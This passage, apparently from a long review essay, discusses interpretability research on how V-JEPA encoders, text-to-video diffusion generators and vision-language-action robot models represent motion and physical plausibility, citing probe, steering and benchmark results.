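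loss = ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

The blocks hide the same part of the picture for the whole clip, so the model can't fill a gap by copying from the next frame. In *Rethinking JEPA*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) say the blocks hide about 90% of the picture on average.

This objective has a useless solution, known as collapse. If both encoders produced the same vector for every video, the predictions would be perfect and the vectors would carry no information. To avoid this, the training never adjusts Ē directly. Its weights slowly follow those of E:

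new Ē = α · old Ē + (1 − α) · E

With α at 0.999, for example, Ē moves a thousandth of the way towards E at each step.

Because the target is a learned vector, the encoder can leave out unpredictable details. Assran and colleagues give the example of a field, where the path of a moving object is worth representing but the position of every blade of grass is not. LeCun, a co-author, argues that models should predict this kind of abstract summary.

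The encoder receives only pixels, from about 22 million samples that include more than a million hours of video and a million still images. Language had some influence on which samples were chosen. The still images come from the labeled dataset ImageNet, and Meta filtered a large set of YouTube videos to resemble collections that people had sorted into named activities, such as "throwing something". Even so, what the encoder learned from each clip depends on language about as little as any large model's knowledge is likely to.

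### Surprise at impossible events

Psychologists test what infants know about objects by showing them a possible event and an impossible one, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. Infants who look longer at the impossible event presumably expected something else. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to the first V-JEPA, which was trained on about two million videos in much the same way as V-JEPA 2.

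They gave the encoder the first frames of a clip, had the predictor produce vectors for the frames that followed, and compared these with the target encoder's vectors for the real frames:

surprise = ‖predicted vectors − actual vectors‖₁

Suppose the predictor's output for the patch beside the screen is (0.9, 0.3), which represents the ball emerging. If the ball appears, the actual vector might be (0.8, 0.3), for a surprise of 0.1. If it doesn't, the vector might be (0.1, 0.2), for a surprise of 0.9. The researchers averaged the surprise over each video and counted the model, which had no training on this task, as correct if the impossible video in a pair had the higher average.

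V-JEPA picked the impossible video in 98% of pairs, against 50% by chance, on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. It scored 66% on GRASP, which covers more physical principles, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses filmed objects. Untrained networks are a better baseline than chance, because some pairs differ in ways unrelated to physics. On GRASP videos about whether objects need support, for example, untrained networks averaged 58%, while a smaller version of V-JEPA averaged 98%.

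On IntPhys, the smaller V-JEPA also did much better than untrained networks on tests of whether objects keep existing, keep their shape and move along continuous paths. On the other benchmarks, it did not significantly outperform untrained networks on collisions, solidity or constant colour. Garrido and colleagues suggest that handling collisions may require a higher frame rate, more examples or the ability to act on objects.

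The 98% score is less impressive than it looks because the paired format makes the test easier. On IntPhys videos about objects that vanish, average surprise was about 0.56 for possible videos and only 0.008 higher for impossible ones. Such a small difference is informative only because the two videos in a pair match pixel for pixel until the violation. When the researchers scored each video alone by its most surprising moment, the larger V-JEPA's error rates were 19–30%, depending on the principle, compared with 24–38% for people. The researchers also chose, for each principle, the number of input frames that gave the model its best score.

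When trained on only 128 hours of distinct footage from instructional videos, repeated many times, V-JEPA still got more than 70% of IntPhys pairs right for every principle. The kind of footage mattered more than the amount, since training only on short clips of hand movements left accuracy almost at chance.

### Whether pixels or text are to blame

VideoMAEv2, which predicts missing pixels, did little better than untrained networks in Garrido and colleagues' tests. The same was true of Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two language models that accept video. The results seem to favor LeCun's position over both alternatives, though neither comparison isolates the cause.

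VideoMAEv2 had different training data as well as a different target. Li, Huang and colleagues at Apple ran a closer comparison. They trained an encoder to reconstruct pixels, froze it, then trained a second model, called SALT, to predict the frozen encoder's vectors. The table shows the results they measured or collected for SALT and other models, in per cent. The V-JEPA 2 in this table learned from the same videos as SALT.

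| Model | What it predicts | IntPhys | GRASP | InfLevel-lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4 | 61.3 | 54.4 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Vectors from an encoder that learns alongside it | 88.5 | 65.1 | 60.0 |
| SALT | Vectors from a frozen, pixel-trained encoder | 95.8 | 58.0 | 58.2 |
| Cosmos-4B | A compressed code for the video | 99.5 | 60.1 | 44.8 |

Predicting a compressed representation seems to help on IntPhys, but the representation need not be learned together with the predictor, since an encoder trained on pixels can supply it. The differences on the other two benchmarks are much smaller.

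Because the language models don't predict future frames, Garrido and colleagues tested them differently, describing the task in words and asking which of two videos was impossible. Qwen2-VL gave the two options nearly equal probability, and Gemini declined to choose in 10–15% of cases, which counted as errors. A wrong answer doesn't show that a model lacks the information internally. The LLaVA models, for example, contained visual evidence that they didn't use in their answers. Qwen2-VL and the Gemini model tested are also old by now.

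Harder scenes nearly eliminate V-JEPA's advantage. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses realistic scenes with moving cameras, arranged in sets of four so that the same motion is possible in one setting and impossible in another. For example, a ball can roll straight along an empty path but not through a brick. V-JEPA 2 was right 57.5% of the time, against 55.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 96.4% for people. Objects in these videos stay hidden for longer, and V-JEPA models process only a few seconds at a time, so limited memory may explain part of the failure. More footage of the same kind may not fix it, since *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) found that V-JEPA models scored at or barely above chance on this benchmark across widely varying amounts of training video.

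### A third of the way through the encoder

The surprise score measures the encoder and predictor together, so it doesn't show how either represents motion. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) examined the encoder by fitting probes to every layer of VideoMAEv2 and of three sizes of V-JEPA 2.

Linear probes trained to separate possible from impossible IntPhys videos stayed near 50% accuracy in V-JEPA 2's early layers. Accuracy rose to 85–95% about a third of the way through the network at every model size, peaked in the middle third, and declined towards the output. The largest VideoMAEv2 showed a similar rise, but its smaller versions did not show it reliably. An encoder trained to predict pixels can therefore contain information about plausibility even though its prediction errors barely reflect it.

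The researchers ran the same analysis on other tasks to test whether every ability appears at this depth. They found a similar jump for detecting whether a video's frames were in the wrong order, but not for counting objects, classifying photographs or classifying actions.

Joseph and colleagues call this depth the "Physics Emergence Zone", but the control tasks suggest that the probe could be detecting only interruptions in a video's normal flow, which occur both when frames are shuffled and when objects vanish. The encoder processes the whole clip at once, including the impossible event, so the probe could succeed even if the encoder doesn't represent the physical principle involved.

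### One ball on a bare floor

To study motion, the researchers generated 392 clips of a single ball, seen from above, rolling in a straight line without friction. They made one clip for each combination of eight directions, seven speeds from one to seven metres a second, and seven starting points. Each clip had 16 frames and lasted two-thirds of a second. In another 280 clips, the ball started at rest and accelerated at a constant rate.

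Probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but they could not reliably read its direction until about a third of the way in, at layer 8 of 24 in the smallest V-JEPA 2. Earlier layers contained traces of direction, but these were tied to particular places in the picture, and no single patch carried enough to identify it. From layer 8 onward, a single patch was enough, and a probe trained on one half of the picture began to work on the other half. By this depth, then, the encoder uses much the same code for "leftward" wherever the ball is.

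Joseph and colleagues also report that acceleration is readable as early as velocity, and conclude that the model doesn't calculate one from the other. The clips are weak evidence for this conclusion, because a probe for acceleration could succeed by reading speed. A ball that starts at rest and accelerates at a m/s² for T seconds has an average speed of aT/2, so in these videos greater acceleration always means greater speed.

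Direction has a similar but less severe problem. The balls started within two metres of the centre along each axis, and the fastest travelled nearly five metres, so a ball that ends up far to the left probably moved left. Some of what the probe reads as direction may be position. However, the probe transfers between halves of the picture, which makes position less likely to be the whole explanation.

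### A circle stored many times over

Joseph and colleagues then described how individual units in the network respond to direction θ by fitting

activity = b₀ + b₁ cos θ + b₂ sin θ

A unit of this kind responds most strongly to one direction, its preferred direction, and its activity falls off smoothly on either side. At layer 8 most units fitted this formula well, and their preferred directions covered the full 360°. Together they form a circular code like the one described at the start for a moving object. At layer 0 the arrangement was disordered. Speed doesn't wrap around as direction does, and it formed no circle at any layer.

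V-JEPA 2 uses many more dimensions to represent direction of motion than the two needed to encode an angle. To count them, the researchers trained a probe to predict the sine and cosine of the direction, removed the dimensions that the probe used, and trained another on what was left. By repeating this, they found 40–50 separate features for direction around layer 8, and up to 80 near the output. They found about 20 for whether a video was physically possible. These numbers depend on how inaccurate a probe must be before the counting stops.

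This redundancy makes direction hard to change. To steer the encoder, the researchers replaced the part of an activation that the probes read with values that made those probes output 90°. They checked the result with a new probe trained on different videos. Before steering, its readings were on average 82.9° from the target, because the balls moved in all eight directions. Replacing the part read by one to five probes left an error above 50°, while replacing the part read by 20 probes reduced it to 11.9°.

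Swapping a single word vector can change a language model's answer about a country's capital. Direction of motion in V-JEPA 2 has no single vector that can be swapped in this way. The two findings are not directly comparable, though, because the steering tests in language models measured the models' output, while Joseph and colleagues measured only the output of another probe. V-JEPA 2 has a predictor, so they could have steered the encoder and checked whether the ball's predicted position changed. Without such a test, the direction code does not meet the causal condition that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg set for a world model. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) examines intervention in a related encoder, VideoMAE.

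### Plausibility and direction

Direction and plausibility become readable at the same depth, so the encoder might compute one from the other. Joseph and colleagues tested this by comparing the dimensions that the two sets of probes use. At layer 8, the direction probes covered 136 of the encoder's 1,024 dimensions and contained 12.9% of the plausibility probes' subspace. A random set of 136 dimensions would contain 13.3% on average. The overlap was at chance level in the other layers too, and the average angle between the two subspaces was about 70°, also roughly what is expected by chance.

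The result doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that the encoder judges plausibility without reusing direction, because the output of a calculation can occupy different dimensions from its inputs. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku compares the number of characters in a line with the line's width, and represents the space left over separately from both. Direction is also irrelevant to many IntPhys violations, in which objects vanish or change shape. A better test would be to remove the direction subspace and check whether the model can still detect a ball that suddenly reverses.

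The two abilities may still rely on the same parts of the network. In the layers around the transition, some attention heads attend mainly to nearby tokens, which few heads do elsewhere in the network. The researchers blocked attention to tokens within a given distance in these layers and rescaled the remaining attention weights. They measured distance in patches across space and in two-frame steps across time.

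| Attention blocked | Direction (R²) | Possible or impossible | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 3 patches | 0.95 | 67.2% | 33.3% |
| Within 1 time step | 0.94 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Within 3 patches and within 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Blocking attention between nearby tokens harmed the model's handling of both motion and plausibility but barely affected its classification of photographs, which is good evidence that both abilities depend on local comparisons across the video. Accuracy on motion direction held up under either of the smaller blocks alone but collapsed when they were combined, which suggests that the network can use either route. Blocking three time steps reduced plausibility accuracy to chance but left direction mostly readable. Because a clip has only eight time steps,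 that block removes more than two-thirds of all connections between tokens, so it affects much more than local attention. The experiment didn't switch off individual heads, so it can't show that the same heads serve both abilities.

### Neither a sentence nor a physics engine

A physics engine, the software that moves objects in video games, keeps a short record for each object. For a ball rolling on a floor, the record might contain its position and two velocity components, vₓ and v_y. The engine uses the same numbers for every purpose, from drawing the next frame to detecting a collision. Some psychologists think people represent objects in a similar way, while others think people rely on separate rules of thumb.

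V-JEPA 2 represents the ball differently from such a record. Speed and direction first become readable at different layers, as though the encoder separated those two quantities instead of splitting motion into horizontal and vertical parts. Direction is also spread over many patches and dimensions rather than stored in one slot for the ball. Joseph and colleagues take this as support for the view that the model uses rules of thumb. But a quantity stored in 40 redundant copies can still be a single quantity, and the main evidence against reuse comes from comparing subspaces.

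The case against a sentence-like format is stronger, at least for direction. The values vary continuously and form a circle, and no unit stands for "left" in the way that a word does. There is mild evidence on the other side, because a code for leftward motion that works anywhere in the picture is more abstract than an image, and Quilty-Dunn and colleagues list abstract content among the properties of a language of thought. Each clip showed only one ball, so researchers can't tell whether the encoder could represent a red ball moving left and a blue one moving right without mixing them up. This untested ability is the one that matters most for combining thoughts. In videos with several colliding objects, direction again became readable at about the same depth, but probes for the velocity of each object fitted poorly, with R² values no higher than about 0.35.

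These probes can find only quantities that the researchers already had words for, such as speed, direction and impossibility, but the encoder may organise motion mainly by something else. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) tries to avoid this by deriving symbols from the statistics of the representations instead of choosing them in advance. But its method produces discrete symbols from any representation, so it can't settle whether the encoder's own representation is discrete.

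The results also depend on the kind of probe. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), which compares V-JEPA 2 with VideoMAE and a video generator, reports that V-JEPA 2 scores 41% on IntPhys 2 with a linear probe but 78% with a probe that can attend to different moments in the video.

Tests on natural video give some reassurance that the findings are not limited to toy scenes. Kim, Kim and Choi (2026), in *V-JEPA-LM*, took 1,200 clips of hands moving objects and made copies that ran backwards, at half speed or in mirror image. They then measured how the encoder's vectors changed. If d is the change for one clip and y is +1 or −1 depending on its direction, the consistency across clips is

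κ = ‖mean of y·d‖² / mean of ‖d‖²

κ is 1 if every clip's representation changes by the same vector and about 0.001 if the changes are random. In the larger version of V-JEPA 2.1, the successor to V-JEPA 2, κ reached about 0.17 for speed. SigLIP, which was trained on captions, had values below 0.002. Eight pairs of clips were enough to find a direction that helped read speed in new clips. V-JEPA therefore has a partly reusable representation of such changes, though most of each change depends on the particular clip.

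With a probe trained on top, V-JEPA 2's encoder and predictor can also predict the next action in kitchen videos. One second before an action began, the correct action was among the system's top five predictions 39.7% of the time, averaged across action types. The best earlier system, which used a large language model, scored 27.6%. V-JEPA 2 predicts only as an observer, while a separate robot version also accounts for the effects of its own movements.

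### Connecting the encoder to a language model

If the encoder's representations had nothing in common with language, a language model should have trouble using them. Assran and colleagues tested this by attaching V-JEPA 2 to a language model with 7 billion parameters. They left the encoder unchanged and trained a projector and the language model on captions and questions, as in other vision-language models. They did the same with three image encoders, using the same 18 million training examples. The table gives scores on three tests of video understanding and the average over seven.

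| Encoder | Learned from | PerceptionTest | MVP | TVBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Video and images, no text | 72.0 | 31.1 | 55.9 | 52.3 |
| Perception Encoder | Images with text | 72.3 | 26.7 | 51.6 | 49.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | Images with text | 72.4 | 26.2 | 48.7 | 48.1 |
| DINOv2 | Images, no text | 67.1 | 22.4 | 47.6 | 45.7 |

An encoder trained without text can evidently give a language model useful information about videos. V-JEPA 2's advantage probably comes from video, since the other three encoders process each frame separately and DINOv2, which also learned without text, came last. Using 88.5 million training examples and a different language model raised V-JEPA 2's average to 59.5, compared with 56.7 for the best similar system.

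High scores don't show how much of the encoder's information went into the answers. A language model that has learned what usually happens in kitchens can describe a kitchen video fluently from very little visual information. A good description may therefore reflect what the language model has learned more than what the encoder represents, which *Probing the Latent World* calls the attribution problem.

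Kim and colleagues found a clear case in which content from the video failed to reach the answer. They connected V-JEPA 2.1 to a small language model and asked 540 questions about relative playback speed, each with three possible answers. They also fitted probes at each stage between the video and the answer. The table shows the results, in per cent, for ordinary training and for training that included specially altered clips. Chance is 33.3%.

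| Stage | Captions and questions | With altered clips |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder (probe) | 86.7 | 86.8 |
| After the projector (probe) | 83.5 | 91.2 |
| Inside the language model, where it answers (probe) | 47–54 | About 96 in later layers |
| The model's answer | 33.7 | 92.8 |

After ordinary training, the information passed through the projector almost intact, but the language model did not use it. Kim and colleagues blame the training examples. A caption mentions only a few features of a clip, and a model can answer most questions about a video from a single frame, so these examples do little to teach it what the motion vectors mean.

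To fix this, they made motion the only clue. For example, they might show the same clip forwards and backwards and ask whether the person is opening or closing a rice cooker. The two versions contain the same frames, so recognising the objects doesn't help. Such clips made up only about 6% of the training examples.

Unlike the probes, the language model had not been trained on these questions at first, and that alone could explain its initial failure. But familiarity with the questions isn't enough to answer them well, because a model with SigLIP trained on the same altered clips reached only 34.8% at the same stage of training. Training on the altered clips also raised V-JEPA's score by 62.9 points on speed questions from an independent benchmark with a different format.

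Direction and speed in V-JEPA could therefore be put into words, but the connection to words had to be learned, and exposure to captions didn't teach it. They are nameable in a weaker sense than some activation directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the model's own computation already links to words in its output. The successful answers also sort speeds into only three categories, while the playback ratios in the test ranged from equal speed to a factor of four. A model could answer every question correctly and still lose most of the encoder's finer distinctions.

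## Video generators that take instructions in words

V-JEPA 2 learned from video without text, and researchers connected it to a language model only later. Text-to-video generators use language from the start, learning from captioned videos and making new videos from a written prompt. The prompt describes roughly what should happen, but the generator has to learn from footage how things move. Researchers have read speed, direction and gravity from the activations of several generators. They have also made a rolling ball reverse direction by changing those activations, which worked more often than asking for the change in words. Generators still produce videos that break simple physical rules.

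### From a sentence to a video

Most of these generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and turn it into a video over many small steps. A text encoder first converts the prompt into vectors. According to *DynamicRad* (2026), modern generators such as HunyuanVideo use a large model as the encoder, for example a language model or CLIP.

A video has too many pixels to process directly, so a second network, a variational autoencoder (VAE), compresses it into what researchers call a latent. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement. The VAE encodes the first frame alone and each later group of four frames together, and divides the width and height by eight. A clip of 81 frames at 832 × 480 pixels becomes 21 compressed frames of 104 × 60 positions.

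The third network, a diffusion transformer, cuts the latent into patches and treats each one as a token. Every token can attend to every other, so a token for the start of the clip can draw on the end. In a common form of training, a program mixes the latent of a real video, Z₁, with random noise, Z₀:

Z(t) = (1 − t) Z₀ + t Z₁

The transformer receives this mixture, the value of t and the caption's vectors c. It learns to predict Z₁ − Z₀, the change that leads from the noise to the video. To make a new video, it starts from pure noise at t = 0 and repeatedly takes a small step along its prediction v:

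Z(t + Δt) = Z(t) + Δt · v(Z(t), t, c)

With 50 equal steps, Δt is 0.02. The VAE then converts the finished latent into frames.

Words can affect every step. In many generators, cross-attention layers let each video token read from the prompt's vectors, while others process text and video tokens in one sequence. Generators also commonly exaggerate the prompt's influence. They predict v once with the prompt and once without it, then combine the two:

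v = v(without) + w [v(with) − v(without)]

In classifier-free guidance, if one number in v is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a weight w of 6 gives 0.8. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) describes this technique for image generators.

### What the prompt settles

A caption such as "a ball rolls to the right" doesn't give the ball's exact speed, its position in each frame or how its shadow changes, so the generator can learn these only from video. But the prompt may supply the outcome. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that when an apple falls in a generated video, it is unclear whether the model has worked out the scene's dynamics or followed the prompt.

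*Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* (2026) tested how much the generated motion depends on the verb in the prompt. The researchers set the verb's vectors to zero in every cross-attention layer of Wan2.1, an open generator from Alibaba, and used another model to score how clearly the motion appeared. The score fell by 1.53 for "push", 1.07 for "bite" and 0.72 for "kick", but rose by 0.10 for "punch". Other words in the prompt may have suggested the punch, or the text encoder may have mixed the verb's meaning into those words' vectors.

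Generators determine much of a video's motion early in the generation process. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) reports that motion planning happens mainly in the first 5 of 50 steps, when the latent is still mostly noise. *DreamTraj* (2026) reads an object's path from the activations of Wan2.2, a later version of Wan, at step 16 of 40, before the generator has rendered any frames.

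### The same probes on three kinds of video model

Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, compared a generator, LTX-Video, with V-JEPA and VideoMAE models. They trained three kinds of probe to judge whether a clip was physically possible:

- A linear probe receives one vector, the average over all places and moments in the clip.
- A multilayer probe, which is a small neural network, receives the same average.
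- A temporal attentive probe receives every token separately and can compare different moments.

The first benchmark was IntPhys 2, which groups clips into sets of two possible and two impossible ones. A set counted as correct only if both possible clips scored higher than both impossible ones, which would happen one time in six with random scores. The second was Minimal Video Pairs (MVP), which pairs similar clips that have opposite answers to the same question. The researchers kept 4,943 pairs about physical plausibility and gave the probes only the videos. A pair counted as correct only if the probe was right about both clips, which would happen 25% of the time with random guesses.

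The table gives the average score over three runs, in per cent, for the best layer of the largest available version of each model.

| Model | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, multilayer | IntPhys 2, temporal | MVP, linear | MVP, multilayer | MVP, temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 45.8 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 87.7 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 54.2 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 86.3 | 94.4 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 36.6 | 39.9 | 58.8 | 43.2 | 71.9 | 92.5 |
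| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 35.3 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 64.7 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 51.0 | 47.7 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 66.4 | 89.9 |
| LTX-Video | 49.7 | 45.1 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 68.6 | 83.0 |

On MVP, LTX-Video has the highest score with the linear probe and the lowest with the temporal probe. On IntPhys 2, VideoMAE moves from last place to first. Averaging may explain part of these shifts, because it blurs information about where and when something happened. Little is lost if a model spreads a signal evenly over its tokens, but if the signal is stored in a few tokens, the probe has to be able to single them out.

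The benchmarks also depend on different cues. When the researchers shuffled the frames, every model's temporal-probe score on MVP fell by at least 13 points. On IntPhys 2, V-JEPA 2.1's score did not change, so some of the success there must come from cues that don't depend on the order of events. The IntPhys 2 results are also noisy because the test had only 51 sets. VideoMAE's lead over V-JEPA 2 is about four sets, and the 78% reported earlier for V-JEPA 2 came from one of three runs that averaged 66%.

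The trained probe scored 95.0% on MVP, but it may extract more information than V-JEPA itself uses. Nearly all the pairs came from InfLevel and GRASP, and on tests from those two sources, V-JEPA's own prediction errors identified the impossible video in only 62–66% of pairs. The probe learned from 2,965 labelled pairs built on the same question templates as the test, so it could have learned cues specific to those templates. Its capacity alone does not explain the score, because it did badly after training on shuffled labels.

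These results don't show which training objective is best, because the models learned from different videos, and the V-JEPA models in the table received frames at 384 × 384 pixels while the others received 224 × 224. LTX-Video was also trained to follow text. Punzo and colleagues compared V-JEPA and VideoMAE encoders of the same size, and V-JEPA still scored significantly higher on MVP, but the training videos differed. A fair test would train the same network on the same videos with each objective.

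### A study with the opposite ranking

In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) found that physical plausibility could be read more accurately from generators' activations than from the encoders'. They obtained a generator's activations for a real video by running the generation process backwards, from the finished latent to noise. They then used linear probes to classify single videos from IntPhys and InfLevel as plausible or implausible. Probes on the small version of Wan averaged 81.3% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for V-JEPA 2. Probes on the compressed latents scored 50%, which is chance, so the transformer had made plausibility readable by a linear probe.

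Much of the gap between Wan and V-JEPA 2 is probably due to the main scores being averaged over all layers. Joseph and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2's early layers score near 50% on IntPhys. If a third of its layers scored 50% and the rest 85%, the mean would be 73%, close to the reported figure. Wan's best layer scored 88.9%, within the range Joseph and colleagues found for V-JEPA 2's better layers.

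The result also depends on how finely the researchers retraced the generation process. The probe scored 82% for Wan with 100 steps but only 57% with 20, even though the video reconstructed with 20 steps still looked faithful.

### Evidence from the generated videos

A generator can contain information about plausibility and still make implausible videos. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, first posted in 2024, Kang and colleagues trained diffusion transformers on simulated two-dimensional mechanics and tested them on conditions outside the training range. According to Esmati and colleagues, making the models larger did not fix their errors under these conditions, and the videos imitated the nearest training example. For instance, a model given a ball faster than any in its training might show it moving at a familiar speed. This is good evidence that those models had not learned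 general laws of motion, but their training was far less varied than that of commercial generators.

In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that video models have broader abilities. They gave Google's Veo 3 a starting picture and a written instruction, and tested it on 62 tasks informally and seven quantitatively. Its training had explicitly prepared it for only one of them, removing noise from a picture. One task was to move a red circle to a green one through a maze on a 5 × 5 grid without crossing a wall. Veo 3 solved 78% of the mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2. With ten attempts, a success rate of about one in seven per attempt would be enough to reach 78% if all the mazes were equally hard.

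A language model rewrote the prompts before they reached Veo, so Wiedemer and colleagues tested the two together. They say the language model probably solved some tasks, such as Sudoku. They checked that another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not reliably solve the mazes, symmetry puzzles or robot navigation from the picture alone. Gemini beat Veo 3 on small mazes when it received them as text, but did worse than Veo 3 on 9 × 9 mazes. The check makes it likely that video generation helps solve the mazes, but isolating the generator's contribution would require switching the rewriter off.

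Veo 3's results also depended on the wording of the prompt. In the symmetry task, it had to complete a pattern with its mirror image, and its first-attempt success rate differed by 40 to 64 percentage points between the best and worst prompts. A failure can therefore come from a poorly worded prompt rather than a missing visual ability.

More recent generators still have trouble with physics. *K2V* (2026) tested Wan2.2-14B on Physics-IQ Verified, where a generator receives the first frame of a real scene and a caption. Over five seconds, its videos strayed further and further from the real footage, even after accounting for natural variation between repeats of the same event. Developers of a rival method ran the test, but the result is consistent with *World Models* (2026), a survey, which concludes that generators capture regularities that correlate with physics but are not firmly constrained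 by physical laws.

*MoAlign* (2025) argues that video generators represent motion too weakly, and gives the example of a CogVideoX video in which a coin floats in the air instead of dropping into a cup. Experiments on a later version of CogVideoX suggest that weak representation does not fully explain such errors.

### Turning a rolling ball around

Kneifl and colleagues simulated 200 clips each of a rolling ball, colliding balls and a ball in flight under different strengths of gravity. They compressed the clips, added noise and recorded the activations of Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0 during one denoising step. The models received the clean first frame and an empty prompt.

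Linear probes worked best on the tokens at and around the object, which make up only 1–2% of the total. Gravity is hard to recover because a single frame doesn't reveal it. Probes recovered it from the activations at one moment in the clip with an R² of 0.41–0.81, compared with 0.07–0.12 from the clean latent at that moment. The transformer evidently gathers information from the whole clip and stores the result at the ball's location.

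Probes on the activations recovered the ball's speed and direction even when the noise was 10,000 times as strong as the signal and probes on the input found nothing. The transformer must find these facts in the first frame or in faint traces under the noise, and put them in a form that a simple probe can read. Kneifl and colleagues say that the transformer adds information beyond its input, but this can't be literally true of facts about a particular clip, such as the exact speed of its ball.

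The researchers then tested whether the models use the direction of rolling when they generate a video. They chose random starting noise from which a model made the ball roll left. From a probe trained on all the tokens separately, they took a vector d for each token that stood for rolling right. During the early, noisy steps, they turned each activation h part of the way towards d. For vectors of equal length with an angle Ω between them, the rule is

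h′ = [sin((1 − α)Ω) h + sin(αΩ) d] / sin Ω

where α sets the strength. If Ω is 80° and α is 0.25, for example, h turns by 20°.

In all three models, steering towards the right made the ball roll right more often than prompting for it did. The prompt worked from 30% of the starting points in Wan, 4% in Open-Sora and 1.7% in CogVideoX. Steering towards the left never made the ball roll right, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the reversals. This is stronger causal evidence than Joseph and colleagues had for V-JEPA 2, because they checked the steered direction only with another probe. Prompts may have more effect in other generators, since these versions animate a given picture and may rely less on text. Words can also have more influence over which object appears. For example, rotating word vectors made SDXL draw a fish instead of a wardrobe.

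The steering does not show that the models have one general variable for "right". Using a separate vector for each token also supplies information about where a ball rolling right would be at each moment, so the steering may have worked by specifying a new path across the picture. Adding a single vector to all tokens, a more direct test for a general variable, did not work. Kneifl and colleagues could also steer only direction, not the other quantities.

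The probes provide better evidence of generality. The researchers trained them in one scene, then changed the floor, the camera angle, the object's shape or the number of balls. The probes still worked after their scale and offset were adjusted on ten new clips. The median R² was 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX, but only 0.30 for Open-Sora, which also responded least to steering.

Tests of V-JEPA 2 with a single ball left open whether a video model can keep the properties of several objects separate. The collision clips provide some evidence on this. In these generators, each ball's speed can be read from the tokens at that ball's location. Position therefore links a property to its object, much as it does on a map. A sentence can instead use grammar to link "fast" to "the red ball", wherever the ball is.

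### Camera motion and the layers that matter

In *CausalAlign*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on camera movement in Wan2.2. They removed or shuffled the information about how the view changes between frames, replaced it with information from another camera path, or inserted information from a matching one. To measure each change's effect, they estimated the camera's path in the finished video and subtracted the effect of a random change of the same size. Both the effect and the accuracy of linear probes rose and then fell across the layers and denoising steps. Fine-tuning that strengthened the information about view changes where it faded reduced one measure of geometric error from 8.4 to 6.5 pixels.

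The layers where a probe works best are not always the ones that most influence the video. When Esmati and colleagues added noise to one layer of the small Wan model at a time, noise in the first nine layers had the largest effect on the physical plausibility of the generated videos, although probes read plausibility best at layer 22. They judged the videos with their own probes, which may not measure physical plausibility as a person would judge it.

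## Robot models built on vision-language models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes an instruction in words and camera images, and outputs robot movements. Developers start from a vision-language model, which has already learned from text and captioned pictures, and train it to imitate recorded demonstrations. Many features inside the resulting models still match words, and changing some of these features changes how a robot arm moves. Instructions also affect what the robot does, but mostly by selecting among tasks the model was trained on. Researchers have hardly tested whether training on movement created representations that the original vision-language model lacked.

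### Two ways to output a movement

OpenVLA is an open model with 7 billion parameters, based on the language model Llama 2. Each of its commands to a robot arm consists of seven numbers: three for how far to move the gripper along each axis, three for how far to rotate it, and one for opening or closing it. OpenVLA divides the range of each number into 256 bins and outputs the bin as a token. If the range runs from −1 to 1, the bin for a value a is

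bin = 256 × (a + 1) / 2, rounded down

The value 0.25 falls in bin 160, because 256 × 1.25 / 2 = 160. Each bin is about 0.008 wide. The model writes a full command as seven tokens in a row.

OpenVLA and several similar models take these tokens from the language model's vocabulary, using a small set that rarely appears in text, as Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. Such a token may once have been a fragment of an obscure word, but after training it stands for a position on a scale of movement sizes. The logit lens could list the token for an activation, but a reader couldn't infer the movement from its spelling. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) adds that many VLAs make little use of the rest of the vocabulary, since they only have to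 output actions.

π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, and its successor π0.5 output the numbers directly. They have a separate transformer for this, the action module, which in π0.5 has about 300 million parameters, a tenth as many as the vision-language part. Its layers attend to the vision-language part's activations for the images and the instruction. It starts from random numbers and refines them in about ten steps, by the same method that many video generators use. If a number starts at 0.85 and the right value is 0.25, the module should predict a change of −0.6 and apply a tenth of it, −0.06, at each step. It can produce a run of 50 commands at once.

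A robot model's output format affects how researchers can study it. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, replaced OpenVLA's activations with copies rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder, which captured 87–96% of the variance. The robot then failed every task unless the replacement was in the last layer. After the same replacement, OpenVLA-OFT, a version that outputs continuous numbers, succeeded in 80% of attempts on average, compared with 95% normally.

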